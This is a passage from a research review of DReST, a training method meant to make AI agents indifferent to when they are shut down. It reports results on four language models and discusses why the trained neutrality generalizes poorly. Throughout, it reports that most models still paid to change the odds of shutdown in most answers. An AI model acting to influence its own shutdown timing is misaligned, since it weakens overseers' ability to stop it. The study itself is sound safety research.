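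The rerun used four other models, put the options in random order, and had the models reason briefly before answering. The team trained each model five times with DReST and five times with an ordinary reward proportional to the score. It then sampled eight answers to each test prompt, four in each of two option orders. The table gives NEUTRALITY on new kinds of task and the share of answers in which the model paid to change the odds of shutdown.

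| Model | NEUTRALITY, ordinary | NEUTRALITY, DReST | Paid, ordinary | Paid, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.031 | 0.798 | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.020 | 0.759 | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.058 | 0.648 | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.036 | 0.880 | 94.4% | 75.4% |

USEFULNESS was at least 0.990 for every DReST model. The NEUTRALITY scores understate how evenly the models choose, because even a model that chose perfectly evenly would average only about 0.90 when the score is estimated from eight answers. Most of the randomness remained when the team compared answers given with the options in the same order, so the order of the options doesn't explain most of it.

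The models still chose randomly between episode lengths in new tasks, but they mostly failed the harder test, paying in about two thirds to nine tenths of their answers. Granite chose lengths least evenly (it had the lowest NEUTRALITY) but paid least often, while gpt-oss-20b had the highest NEUTRALITY and paid more often than Granite or Qwen. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that higher NEUTRALITY makes a model pay less often.

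DReST reduced paying more when the model had less to gain from it. On 300 prompts where paying raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points, DReST lowered the rate of paying by 17 to 27 percentage points compared with the ordinary reward, to 44.6% for Qwen and 48.3% for Granite. The team added this test after noticing the pattern in the main results, so they were partly looking for something they had already seen. The pattern is also evidence against full Neutrality. Paying raises the expected score only by making a late shutdown more likely, which a neutral model ignores, so the size of the gain shouldn't affect its choice. These models still seem to give the extra time some weight, though less than before.

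Greater randomness in the models' answers wouldn't fully explain DReST's effects. It would pull a rate of 87% towards 50%, but it wouldn't pull Qwen's rate on the low-gain test from 70.9% to below 50%. On other prompts, the DReST models stayed fairly consistent. They influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when this improved the work, and in only 3% to 8% when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. They hardly ever gave anything up for an earlier shutdown. Raising the untrained Qwen model's temperature to 1.6 changed its rates by at most about two percentage points. This comparison isn't decisive, because the team acknowledges that no temperature made that model as random as DReST did.

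The training prompts help explain why the models carried over so little of what they learned. In every prompt, the model knew exactly when each option would end. A policy that chooses at random between lengths when they are certain, but maximizes its expected score when they are uncertain, would earn full marks in training and pay every time in the harder test. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, the share of revealing prompts was zero, so the reward couldn't favour Neutrality over this policy.

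The proposal depends on agents generalizing from deterministic environments to uncertain ones without being trained to do so. The team suggests that companies take the deterministic environments they already use, add ways for an agent to affect how long it runs, and train with DReST. It hopes the agents will then be neutral in the uncertain conditions of real use. Thornley's five premises imply that they will, if the agents are competent in the ways the premises require. In the rerun, all four models moved in the predicted direction, but even in Granite, which paid least, the trained preference would be a poor safeguard.

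### Whether a simpler condition carries over better

If training can fail to instil "get the coin", it can presumably fail to instil POST. Cullen and colleagues repeat Thornley's argument that POST should still be easier to instil than good values. On this argument, POST is simpler, and a trainer can reward it accurately because anyone can observe how long an episode lasted. They haven't yet tested this by training agents on POST and on an alternative, then comparing how well each carries over to new environments.

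An accurate reward does remove one source of error, but the reward in CoinRun was also accurate, and the agent ran past the coin.

The argument from simplicity is harder to assess, because it depends on how simple a condition is for the network to learn compared with the alternatives. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal. Their agents learned "move right" instead of "get the coin", even though both are easy to state. POST also has simple alternatives, such as "vary the answer when a prompt offers two shutdown times". The rerun suggests that the models learned something close to that.

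In the gridworlds, the PPO agents' NEUTRALITY fell by 12% and their USEFULNESS by 16% from training boards to new ones. For the A2C agents, the drops were 8% and 19%. Compared roughly, the lack of preference about length held up somewhat better than coin collecting did. But the two scales aren't equivalent, because NEUTRALITY is measured by entropy, which changes little near an even split. Collecting coins on a new board also takes navigation, so some of the drop in USEFULNESS reflects poor skill rather than a wrong goal.

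In the language models, preferring better work carried over almost perfectly, but the untrained models already had that preference, with USEFULNESS scores of at least 0.993, so training only had to preserve it. Choosing randomly between lengths was new to them and carried over less completely. This comparison suggests that how well a preference carries over depends more on whether the model already has it than on whether it is simple. Zhang and colleagues' work on risk also supports this, since the caution they trained fits in one short formula but carried over only partly to much larger gambles.

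A fair test would start with models that have neither disposition, then train one group on POST and another on a different safety condition, such as accepting requests to stop, with the same number of prompts for each group. It would then search for situations where each group fails, as a regret-based adversary does, instead of averaging over random prompts. Researchers could also use this search on small boards to find places where a DReST agent always picks the same trajectory length, then add those places to its training.

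The two DReST papers come from overlapping teams, so a replication by others would also be useful. Cullen and colleagues plan to move to larger environments, including Procgen (the game collection that contains CoinRun), and to tasks in which language models operate computers.
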